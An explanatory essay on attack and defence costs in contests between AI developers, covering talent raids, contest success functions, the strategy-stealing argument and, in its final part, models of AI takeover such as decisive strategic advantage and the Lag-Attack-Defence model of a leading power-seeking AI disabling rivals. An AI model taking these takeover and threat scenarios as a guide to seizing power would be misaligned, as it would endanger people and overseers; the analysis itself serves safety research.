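# Attack and defence costs in contests between AI developers

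## What attack and defence cost, and how cost combines with size

AI developers compete for customers. They also compete for researchers, secret model files, a lead in capability and influence over the rules that bind the industry, all of which affect how safely the technology develops. In each contest, one company tries to take something that another is trying to keep. Taking it may cost more or less than keeping it, and that difference partly determines what a small developer can hope to keep.

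In one such contest, Meta, the owner of Facebook, has competed for researchers since 2025 with Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco start-up founded by Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT). Meta tried to rehire Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the lab who had earlier spent eleven years at Meta. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), Meta offered him a package worth up to $1.5 billion if he earned the top bonuses and its shares did exceptionally well. Tulloch refused, but joined Meta a few months later for undisclosed pay.

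Meta had hired five of Thinking Machines Lab's founding members by April 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*, and seven or more soon afterwards, according to Tech Times' *Meta Raids $12B AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). Joshua Gross had helped build Tinker, the lab's first product, which customers use to adapt large language models to narrow tasks. Luke Metz, another co-founder, returned to OpenAI and then, as Fried reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026), joined Meta in August. By November a third of the lab's team had left, some of them for Meta, according to Стаценко (2026) in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

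The lab is still operating, though. It hired Soumith Chintala, the creator of the widely used AI software PyTorch, from Meta to be its chief technology officer, and it grew to about 130 people. Investors put in $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. By November 2026 they were preparing to invest another $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, but the round had not closed when *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) appeared. Meta did not keep Tulloch for long. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported in September that he was leaving, having waited until Meta launched its new family of models and its Muse assistant.

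### Ground, attacker, defender, cost ratio

In these contests, *ground* is anything one developer holds that another can take or wear away, provided that it matters for safety who holds it. The *attacker* is the developer trying to take it or wear it away, and the *defender* is the one trying to keep it. Neither term implies blame, since hiring a rival's researcher is ordinary business and often good for the researcher. A company can also be both. Meta was the attacker when it tried to hire Tulloch and the defender when the lab tried to hire Chintala.

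The *cost ratio* is what the attacker must spend to succeed, divided by what the defender has spent. Suppose a lab has spent $10 million on pay and shares to keep a researcher, and a rival would have to offer her at least $30 million to hire her away. The cost ratio is then 3. A ratio above 1 favours defence because the attacker has to outspend the defender to win, while a ratio below 1 means the attacker can win by spending less than the defender.

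Nobody outside the two companies can work out this ratio for Tulloch. The offer he refused could have been worth $1.5 billion, which gives a lower bound on the price of moving him at that time. What Meta eventually paid would give an upper bound on what it needed to pay, but that figure is not public, and neither is the lab's spending to keep him. Some press accounts are misleading on this point. ynet's *מה באמת קורה בתעשיית ה-AI*, for instance, says Meta recruited him with the $1.5 billion package, which the Journal's account contradicts. The price of moving him may well also have fallen between the refusal and the acceptance for reasons that had little to do with money.

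*Small* and *large* refer to the money, computing power and staff that a developer can put into a contest, not to the quality of its models. A developer with the best models can still be small compared with its opponent.

### Why it matters who holds the ground

Researchers take their skill with them when they change employers, but employers do different things with the results. The clearest difference is in how they handle *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Meta publishes the weights of many of its models, so anyone can download, run and alter them, and nobody centrally controls their use. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keep the weights of their main models private and sell access through monitored software interfaces, partly to block harmful content and uses such as hacking. Publishing weights speeds up independent research but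 removes the developer's power to refuse a use. The same technical advance can therefore have different consequences depending on which company makes it.

Size does not separate careful developers from careless ones. Thinking Machines Lab is tiny beside Meta, but it too published an open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026, according to Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones*. A researcher who left the lab for Meta was therefore moving between employers with similar habits in this respect. Companies that keep their weights closed also have critics, including some insiders. ynet reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and gave up shares due to vest in two months, accused the industry of deliberately compromising on controls to keep up with competitors. It also reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI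 safety research, warned as he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit that the whole industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk enough. Coxon's accusation is one man's account, and neither statement ranks the developers by care, but they make it hard to assume that any group of developers is safe because of its size or its policy on weights.

A high cost ratio helps developers keep whatever position they already hold, so it is not good in itself. It helps a reckless developer keep a lead it should not have just as much as it helps a cautious one keep refusing a dangerous use. Coxon's complaint also suggests that the contest itself can harm safety, whoever wins, if developers cut corners to compete.

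### How far apart the developers are

These companies' capital spending now goes mostly on chips and data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected their plans for 2026 as they stood in October: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta, a total of $720–740 billion. Meta's plan is about seventy times the $2 billion that Thinking Machines Lab raised in its last completed round. SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, planned capital spending of $88.1 billion for 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times.

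Revenue is just as uneven. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in $127.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Microsoft $92.3 billion, as ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI in the same quarter. Thinking Machines Lab's revenue is somewhat above $100 million a year, an amount Alphabet takes in about every two hours. OpenAI is thus a small developer in a contest with Google but a very large one against Thinking Machines Lab.

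The revenue figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are not fully comparable. Both sell partly through cloud companies, but Anthropic counts those sales in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). The order of the two can also change quickly, so a ranking of developers by size may change during the contest it is meant to explain. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion at the end of that year and a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, while OpenAI's tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion.

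These totals overstate what the companies could spend on a contest with a rival. Much of the capital spending pays for computing power that they rent out to customers, and money spent on a data centre cannot also pay a researcher. The large developers also have less cash to spare than they did. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of free cash flow (what is left after running costs and capital spending) in the third quarter of 2025, and minus $45.2 billion a year later. Investors have noticed, and The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) describes sharp falls in the shares of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta after their autumn results.

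A small developer can also draw on a larger company's money. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI developers buy, was in talks to supply about half of Thinking Machines Lab's new funding round. The amount of money a developer can and will put into a contest matters more than its balance sheet, which is only a rough guide to that amount.

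### Turning spending into success

A *contest success function* is a formula that turns both sides' spending into the attacker's chance, or degree, of success. Economists use such functions to study competition and conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use one to make precise an old idea from the study of war, the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests and S the attacker's success. Then

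E[S] = F(A, D)

where E[S] is the success that the attacker can expect and F is the contest success function.

Estimating the costs of attack and defence requires choosing how to measure them. Garfinkel and Dafoe list money, capabilities (for an army, the number of armoured divisions) and the loss of well-being that the spending causes. Money is the easiest to count. The loss of well-being is hard to observe, but it is often what matters to strategy, since a million dollars means more to a start-up than to Meta. Estimates also require a measure of success. For an invasion, this might be the area captured, its economic value, or a yes or no.

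The definition of success can determine who seems to have won. Meta did well against Thinking Machines Lab if success means the number of founders hired, but it has so far failed to stop the lab from competing, and the lab's valuation has more than tripled.

Garfinkel and Dafoe then define two measures of the balance. For *ratio-for-success*, fix the level of success s that the attacker wants, find the smallest investment that achieves it, and divide the defender's investment by that:

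ratio-for-success = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = s)

For *success-from-a-ratio*, fix the ratio r of the defender's investment to the attacker's, and calculate how well the attacker can expect to do:

success-from-a-ratio = F(D / r, D)

One way to compare attack and defence costs is to find the ratio between the two sides' spending that an attack needs to succeed. Another is to start from a known ratio, such as equal spending, and find how well an attack does.

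Garfinkel and Dafoe's article uses the inverse of the cost ratio. Their ratio-for-success divides the defender's investment by the attacker's, so a higher number means an easier attack. The cost ratio divides the attacker's spending by the defender's, as in the definition by the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann that Garfinkel and Dafoe generalise. A ratio-for-success of one third corresponds to a cost ratio of 3.

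Their version repairs two weaknesses in older definitions. Sean Lynn-Jones, another scholar of international security, had described the balance as a single number. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. That implies that $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million, which need not be true. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this problem by tying the ratio to what the defender has spent, but they still treat success as all or nothing, and as certain once the attacker has spent enough. A cost ratio is therefore complete only when it is given together with how much success the attacker is after and how much the defender has spent. The defender's spending matters because the ratio can change as both sides spend more. In the cases that Garfinkel and Dafoe model, it moves first towards the attacker and later towards the defender.

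Garfinkel and Dafoe also insist that a balance exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. When historians speak of "the" balance, they mostly mean the balance for European states trying to seize territory. Likewise, there is no general answer to whether Meta or Thinking Machines Lab has the advantage. Thinking Machines might be hard to hack but easy to hire from. It might also lose staff to Meta but keep them when a rival with less money or a worse reputation tries to hire them. The advantage of moving first is separate, and Garfinkel and Dafoe leave it out of the balance.

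### A worked example

The numbers that follow are an illustration and describe no real company. Two developers fight over a piece of ground that is worth 16 to each of them. A unit of effort costs the defender 1 and the attacker 3, perhaps because the defender already knows its own staff and systems. Chances are proportional to effort, so that if the defender puts in d units and the attacker a units,

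defender's chance of holding = d / (d + a)

Both sides choose their effort at the same time, and each adds effort until a little more would cost more than it gains. The defender chooses 3 units and the attacker chooses 1. Each side spends 3, and the defender holds with probability 75%. Neither can gain by changing only its own effort. If the attacker went up to 2 units, its chance of winning would rise from 25% to 40%, which is worth 2.4, but the extra unit would cost 3.

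Now make the attacker large. There are two ways to do this, and they can also occur together.

| Case | Defender spends | Attacker spends | Defender holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize worth 16 to both | 3 | 3 | 75% |
| Prize worth 48 to the attacker, 16 to the defender | 4 | 12 | 50% |
| Prize worth 16 to both, defender can afford only 1 unit | 1 | 3.9 | 43% |
| Prize worth 48 to the attacker, defender can afford only 1 unit | 1 | 9 | 25% |

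In every row, a unit of effort costs the attacker three times as much as it costs the defender. The attacker must match the defender's effort unit for unit to have an even chance of success, so the cost ratio at even odds is 3. For a 75% chance the ratio is 9, and no finite amount of spending guarantees success. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the ratio-for-success at even odds is one third in every row, and success-from-a-ratio at equal spending is 25%, which is the attacker's share in the top row. Even with a cost ratio that strongly favours defence, the defender loses three times out of four if the attacker spends nine times as much.

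The calculation does not include wealth. The attacker in the top row would still spend 3 if it had a thousand times more money, because further effort would still not be worth the cost. Size changes the result only when it changes what the prize is worth to one side, or when one side runs out of money before spending as much as it would like.

When neither side runs out of resources, the defender's chance of holding depends on each side's ratio of the prize's value to that side's cost per unit of effort. The chance equals the defender's ratio divided by the sum of the two ratios. In the top row, the defender's ratio is 16 and the attacker's is 16/3, so the defender has a 75% chance of holding. In the next row, the attacker's ratio is 48/3, which is also 16, so the chance is 50%.

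Large developers plausibly have more at stake. Suppose a researcher has an idea that makes computing power go 1% further. The idea is worth $1.4 billion to a developer with capital spending of $140 billion, roughly Meta's plan for 2026, but only $20 million to a lab with $2 billion to spend on computing. This makes the offer to Tulloch look less eccentric. But a small developer may also have a lot at stake if losing its founders would put it out of business. The stakes change the defender's chance of winning only if they differ between the two sides. If the prize is worth 48 to both sides in the example, each spends 9 and the defender's chance is back at 75%.

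Outside investors can help a lot when a defender is running out of money, up to a point. If the defender in the third row can afford 2 units instead of 1, it holds 61% of the time. If it can afford 3, it holds 75% of the time, and further funds change nothing because it would not choose to spend them. A funding round can help a small lab in this way, but it does nothing about an attacker who values the prize more.

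The percentages also depend on the assumption that a little more effort slightly raises the chance of winning. In some contests, the side that makes the greater effort always wins. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) studies contests of this kind in which both sides use up their effort whether they win or lose. Each side then picks its effort at random from a range so that the other cannot predict it.

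With the numbers of the example, their solution has the defender holding 83% of the time when the prize is worth 16 to both, because the attacker often does not compete. When it is worth 48 to the attacker, the odds are even again. Their model has no budget limit, but one is easy to add. If the defender can spend only 1 unit, the attacker can top any bid for a little over 3, and the defender holds less than 1% of the time. A small budget is therefore a much greater disadvantage when the top bid wins than when chances are proportional to effort. Hiring probably lies somewhere in between, because a researcher accepts only one offer but, as Tulloch's first answer to Meta suggests, does not always choose based on money.

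Betto and Thomas mainly study contests in which the fight can change the value of the prize. In these contests, lower effort costs are not a reliable advantage. They construct examples in which the player with higher costs and less to gain from winning comes out ahead, and others in which a player would do better to handicap itself. A raid on a research team might be such a contest if the bidding breaks up the team the attacker wanted.

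## The view that every developer can keep its share

The worked example covered a single fight over one piece of ground. Developers meet in many fights over many years, and a small developer could lose several and still end up with the same share of the total as it started with. One argument in AI safety research supports expecting roughly that outcome. If one party finds a good way to turn resources into more resources, others can use it too, so nobody should fall behind.

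### The argument from 99 groups

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that unaligned AI (AI systems with goals that people do not share) controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, the 100 players differ only in what they want. Each should then expect to end up with a hundredth of the influence, which leaves the humans together with 99%.

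The *strategy-stealing assumption* is that for any strategy an unaligned AI has for influencing the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous one that captures about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later what to use it for. Despite its name, the assumption is only that an equally good strategy exists, not that the humans steal the AI's.

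*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives an example closer to the case of companies. A hedge fund with $1 million accidentally hands $100,000 to a competitor. The hedge fund can split its remaining $900,000 into nine funds that invest as the competitor does, and so expect to keep nine tenths of the total. If it cannot match the competitor's returns, its share shrinks every year. If two investors start with equal amounts, and one triples its money each year while the other doubles it, the slower one has 40% of the total after one year and less than 2% after ten.

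Christiano credits the argument to Jessica Taylor, who proves a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her games, each player chooses an action and a rule then divides a prize of size 1 among them. The rule treats all players alike, so if two of them swap actions, they swap shares. Some unknown fact about the world may also affect the division. For any whole number k above 1, Taylor shows that

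a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize

whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, as long as the coalition knows the other players' strategies. Take k = 100, with 99 players in the coalition and one outside it. Each member chooses its action at random, with the same odds as the outsider. By symmetry all 100 players expect the same share, so the outsider expects one hundredth. Against a larger group of outsiders, the coalition splits into copies of that group. Members need to coordinate only within each copy, so the big coalition does not have to be better organised than the small one.

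A minority has no such guarantee. Taylor also describes a game in which each player names a number and the prize goes to those who named the most popular one. A majority can secretly agree on a number picked at random. If there are a thousand possible numbers, the minority as a whole can expect at most a thousandth of the prize, even if it includes nearly half of the players. Christiano likewise holds that a majority can copy a minority's strategies but not the reverse, because some strategies work by favouring people who share one's values, and a minority has fewer such people to favour.

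### From humans and AI to developers

Both authors write about humans and AI systems. Applying the argument to companies is difficult because no developer holds a majority. Even Amazon accounts for only about 30% of the capital spending that the four largest spenders planned for 2026, and a start-up's share is smaller still. Taylor's theorem therefore guarantees nothing to any single developer.

For every developer to keep its share, a small one must be able to do what a large one does on a smaller scale and get a proportionally smaller result. This requires that small developers can copy large ones' strategies, that returns are proportional to resources, and that nobody can destroy what others hold. For example, suppose two developers hold 100 and 10 units, and each puts a fifth of its holdings into a contest. If their costs are equal and their chances of winning are proportional to what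 they put in, the smaller one has a 2/(20 + 2), or 9.1%, chance of winning, which equals its share of the 110 units they started with.

Companies in this industry copy one another's products. When Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, programmers were already using Cursor, an app built largely on Anthropic's models, and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites figures from the market research firm CB Insights that put the three companies at roughly equal shares, totalling more than 70% of the market. Microsoft is far larger than the other two, so size did not determine their shares. But Cursor relied on a competitor for its main input, which left it poorly placed to copy others' products.

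A developer can fail to copy a competitor's strategy because the competitor hides it, or because the developer knows the strategy but cannot carry it out. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of a hedge fund that knows its competitor trains a machine learning model on market data but has no engineers able to do the same. The fund would need much less skill if it had the competitor's code and data. A small AI developer may be unable to copy a giant training run on a smaller scale. If it has a fiftieth of the money needed, it cannot do a fiftieth of the run and expect a fiftieth of the benefit.

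Taylor raises the related difficulty that a player's best move depends on its position, so the player needs to copy how its rival turns a position into a plan. Google can promote its assistant to people who already use its other products. A start-up can't, but it may not need to. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) finds that Anthropic's Claude does well in the consumer market with a small group of users because it earns much more per user than its larger rivals.

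The same research casts doubt on the idea that developers compete for a fixed prize. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* uses app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, and finds that major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little evidence that the leading assistants took users from one another. In a growing market, a developer can lose share and still have more money each year to spend on defence. However, the data cover only competition for customers, and they leave out business contracts and sales through software interfaces. Competition for researchers and for technical leadership is closer to a contest over a fixed prize, since a researcher usually works for one employer at a time and only one developer can have the most capable model.

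### When attack is cheaper than defence

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The one that worries him most, that people may not manage to align AI at all, has little to do with contests between companies. Several of the others depend on one side having more to protect.

For example, humans need to stay alive, but an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips does not need them to, so it could gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague. In other cases humans could have the advantage, because machines depend on complex infrastructure. If an AI does whatever its owner wants, an attacker can persuade the owner instead of attacking the AI. The owner's surest defence is to avoid other people, which is a large sacrifice. A developer that keeps its model weights secret also has to guard them, unlike one that publishes them.

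The view can also fail when people spend their resources on different things. Christiano thinks that if an AI with 1% of resources spends everything on future influence while humans spend a tenth of theirs, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence. A developer that pays for safety research and turns down profitable but dangerous business is in roughly the same position as the humans. He expects this to matter less than it first appears, partly because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with gathering and defending resources.

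Threats are harder to answer. Suppose 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority cannot copy that strategy, because it has far more to lose. Christiano says he could imagine this being a serious problem.

A tiny group might also skip the bargaining and destroy the others. It would then have everything, however slowly its resources had been growing, and if the attack succeeded before the victims could respond, they would have no chance to copy it. Steve Byrnes argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that well-behaved artificial general intelligences (AIs with broadly human-level abilities or better) would in many scenarios fail to stop dangerous ones. His reasons include an imbalance between offence and defence and people's reluctance to trust even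 the good systems. He doubts that better cybersecurity or global coordination would solve the problem.

Christiano answers that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. He concedes that the assumption "isn't really true" but considers it close enough to act on while looking for the places where it fails. His answer is convincing when the majority can see the threat coming and is willing to act together, but much less so when the minority can prepare in secret.

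A small developer cannot stop a larger rival from destroying what it holds on its own, so it has to rely on courts, governments and other companies. The law prohibits most outright sabotage, but some assets still cost little to destroy. Publishing a company's trade secret, for example, ends its value as a secret and requires little money.

### Caution as a handicap

*Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* uses a small game to show that threats can decide the outcome even if nobody carries them out. There are two players, A and B, and at most one can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance of disaster. If A passes, B has the same options, except that B's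 button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

B would press, since pressing is worth 1.8 to it and passing is worth 1.5. A can work this out in advance, so passing is worth 1.2 to A, pressing 1.8 and surrendering 2, and A surrenders. B is then certain to win without pressing the button. If B had A's concern for the other side, both would pass and have an even chance. The more cautious player loses here because its opponent is known to be less cautious, and copying would not help A unless it stopped caring about disaster.

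Taylor's proof does not cover this game, because the prize can vanish. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the same discussion that once people have solved alignment, the contest for long-run resources is mostly over a fixed total. He accepted that holding one's share might still require very unpleasant defensive measures, such as living in a bunker to escape biological weapons. A race between AI developers, though, takes place before anyone has solved alignment. If one developer would rather see a rival win than risk a catastrophe, and the rival does not share that preference, their position is closer to this game than to Taylor's theorem.

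In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values could still lose in the long run if alignment works and people can direct AI towards whatever they value. His main example is a "locust-like" value system, which favours growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. Locusts might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which nobody who wanted to use the galaxy, even for paperclips, would do. Ordinary arms races leave both sides worse off, so both have a reason to negotiate a way out. Locusts don't have that reason because they value burning the resources.

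The locusts' speed matters less if space warfare is *defence-dominant*, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Slower civilisations would then lose the race for unclaimed galaxies but keep those they have. Otherwise, they must build up weapons against an opponent that enjoys building them. Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that defence wins in space, and their confidence surprises him. One commenter on the talk guessed that the probability of defence winning is about 80%, and that leaving the locusts unchecked would lose roughly 20% of the future's value.

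Defence-dominance protects what a party holds, but not necessarily its share of the total. A developer with 10 units out of 110 may be able to keep all 10 against any attack. If everyone else grows from 100 units to 990, its share still falls from about 9% to 1%. A high cost ratio can therefore let a small developer survive even as it becomes less important.

Carlsmith is writing about the very long term, but other handicaps on his list apply more readily to companies than the locust example does. An agent with scruples may refuse to lie or steal, and one that stops to reflect may lose to one that does not. He admits that he can choose whichever opponent good values do worst against. Bad values can also bring handicaps, and a developer's carefulness may attract customers and researchers. Carlsmith tentatively thinks the best futures would need firm limits on competition, at least from locust-like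 values, though he finds the powers needed to enforce such limits frightening.

### A defence bill that does not shrink

Even if every strategy is easy to copy and nobody destroys anything, a small developer's share can shrink because part of the cost of defence is the same for everyone. Suppose two developers hold 100 and 10 units, and each must spend 5 on defence to keep the rest. They are left with 95 and 5, so the smaller one's share falls from 9.1% to 5%, although neither has attacked the other. If defence had instead cost each of them 5% of its holdings, they would have 95 and 9.5, and the smaller one's share would still be 9.1%.

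In general, if the larger developer holds L, the smaller one holds s and each pays a fixed cost c, then

smaller developer's share = (s − c) / (L + s − 2c)

which falls as c rises and reaches zero when the bill equals everything the smaller developer has.

The smaller developer's share keeps falling if both developers must spend 5 units on defence every year. Suppose that whatever remains after defence doubles annually. The smaller developer spends 5 of its 10 units, doubles the other 5, and so stays at 10. The larger one grows from 100 to 190, then 370, then 730, and after three years the smaller one's share is 1.4%. A developer starting with 9 units would shrink to 8, then 6, then 2, and would have too little for the next year's defence. One starting with 12 would grow. Near the 10-unit threshold, a modest outside investment can decide whether a small developer survives.

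The example assumes that both developers have the same security costs. A small developer may attract fewer attackers and need less protection, unless its models are as good as a large developer's, because then its weights are equally worth stealing. Real security costs may also be much less than half of a developer's budget.

Small developers can reduce the burden of defence by sharing it. If each defence takes 5 units, ten developers with 10 units each have 50 left in total after defending themselves separately, while a single developer with 100 has 95 left. If one 5-unit defence can cover all ten, they also have 95 left. A lab that rents computing power from a cloud company may already share some security costs with other customers in this way, but it then depends for its defence on a company that may also be a competitor.

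## The view that the leader can strike before others can defend

A fixed defence cost takes years to weaken a small developer. A rival that gets far enough ahead might act sooner, by disabling the others before they have any defences. The outcome would then depend on which developer gets that far ahead first. The *leader* is the developer with the most capable models, a *follower* is any developer behind it, and the *lag* is the time by which the follower trails. The leader need not be the largest developer, so a small one could be the threat.

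### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of lead a *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI project has one if its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. One way to gain such a lead is an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. In it, an AI system that is better than people at designing AI builds an even better designer, which then builds a better one, and rivals fall further behind each time.

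*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* compares the leader's position with that of the United States early in the Cold War, when no other country had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted to attack before the Soviet Union caught up, but President Eisenhower balked at the number of people an attack would kill. The article therefore calls an advantage decisive only if its holder can, and might plausibly be willing to, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own.

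Even the atomic bomb may not have been enough for the United States to dominate the world. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the country could have done so by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

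The speed of AI progress also matters. Early writers on the subject often imagined systems built from explicit logic, which might go from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks. Large language models need long training runs, so *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* expects the same progress to take months or years, with several projects making it at once. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* sets out and then disputes a common objection along these lines, that one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world, and that its rivals will be only slightly weaker and can form coalitions against it.

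A small lead can still be decisive if the leader can do enough damage before the lead runs out. Whether it can depends on how long the lead lasts compared with how long attack and defence take.

### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, make this comparison in a draft paper on whether one superintelligent AI system or several will shape the future. Their model is about AI agents that plan strategically and seek power, and it uses four lengths of time:

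- *takeoff time*, from when an AI system comes into existence until it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence
- *lag*, from the start of the first system's takeoff to the start of the second's
- *attack time*, which a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack
- *defence time*, which it needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence

In the simplest version, the leader attacks as soon as it can and the follower defends as soon as it can. An attack permanently disables an opponent that has not finished its defence, and always fails against one that has.

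Start the clock when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can strike once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The follower is safe once the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time have passed. Takeoff takes equally long for both, so it cancels out, and the leader wins outright when

attack time < lag + defence time

The follower survives only if the lag plus its defence time is less than the attack time. The leader therefore wins if defence takes longer than attack, even with no lag, or if the lag is longer than the attack time, however quick the defence is.

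Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model each with a bell curve that has a mean and a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread), and work out how often the inequality holds. They give two cases but don't specify a unit of time.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Probability that the leader wins outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | close to 1 |
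| 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | about 0.003 |

In the top row, defence takes half as long as attack. If time is used as a proxy for cost, the cost ratio is 2, which favours defence. With no lag, the leader would win only about 2% of the time. With the lag of 60, the leader is almost certain to win, because the follower starts too late for the favourable cost ratio to help.

In the bottom row, the lag and the defence time add up to 18 on average, well short of the 30 that the attack needs. But the result is sensitive to the lag. With the other numbers unchanged, the leader's chance is about 5% at a lag of 20, 50% at 27, and about 95% at 34.

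In this model, progress that speeds up attack and defence equally helps the leader, unless the lag shrinks too. In the bottom row of the table, if better AI halves both attack and defence times but leaves the lag at 15, the attack takes 15 on average and the follower needs 16.5, so the leader becomes the favourite. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider the reverse case. With an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the leader just wins. If a shortage of resources makes attack and defence both take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 but the follower is safe after 126, so the leader no longer wins.

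Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that someone who expects a lag of months, and attack and defence times of days, should put the probability that the leader wins at 92% or more. This figure illustrates their method and is not a forecast. They argue provisionally that attack will be faster than defence, because a defender that has fixed only a few weaknesses is still open to attack through the others. They are less definite about the lag, which should shrink as more projects fill the gaps between leader and follower, but could be long if capabilities advance in unpredictable jumps.

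Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's result that takeoff time cancels out conflicts with one of Bostrom's arguments. They quote his example of two projects, one six months ahead of the other, that each need a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. Progress is slow for nine months, up to what he calls the crossover point, and then fast for three. The leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover, which Bostrom thinks would give it a decisive strategic advantage. This pattern makes no difference in their model, because a completed defence holds against attackers of any capability. If a far more capable attacker could break through completed defences, Bostrom would be right that the shape of the takeoff matters. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open which assumption is more realistic.

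### What makes a leader hold back

A leader that can win may still decide not to attack. In a later version of the model, each side weighs the possible outcomes, and the leader attacks only if

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking

where p is its own estimate of the chance of success. Suppose it values winning at 100 and leaving the follower alone at 50. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than not attacking, also at 50, any chance of success is enough. If failure is worth 0 to it, it needs a chance above 50%, and if failure is worth −100, it needs one above 75%.

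Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders almost always to attack unless there is a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade with the other systems. They expect followers almost always to defend, because failing to stop an attack is no worse than never having tried. This reasoning leaves out the resources used for defence, which can be a large part of what a small developer has.

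More rivals make outright victory harder, since the leader has to beat all of them. If it had a 90% chance against each, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 59% chance of beating five and a 35% chance of beating ten. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks, which would slow each one. Rivals with different weaknesses would slow the leader further. But ten developers that rent computing power from the same cloud company may be little harder to disable than a single developer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that having more projects makes it harder to avoid building dangerous systems.

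Doubt about who is ahead has a similar effect. Suppose an AI system knows that six months separate it from its rival, but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. An attack takes four months to prepare and a defence takes three. If the system is ahead, its attack succeeds, because the rival starts six months later and needs three more months to build a defence. If it is behind, the rival's defence has been ready for months, and the rival may destroy it while it is still preparing. Its chance of success is therefore no better than half, so defending looks more attractive.

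Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest giving AI systems less information about one another's capabilities. Political scientists, by contrast, usually expect better information to prevent wars by helping the two sides agree on a bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein exclude bargains from their model on the grounds that a leader would still gain from attacking after the follower had made concessions. This advice applies poorly to companies, because they can sign contracts that courts enforce.

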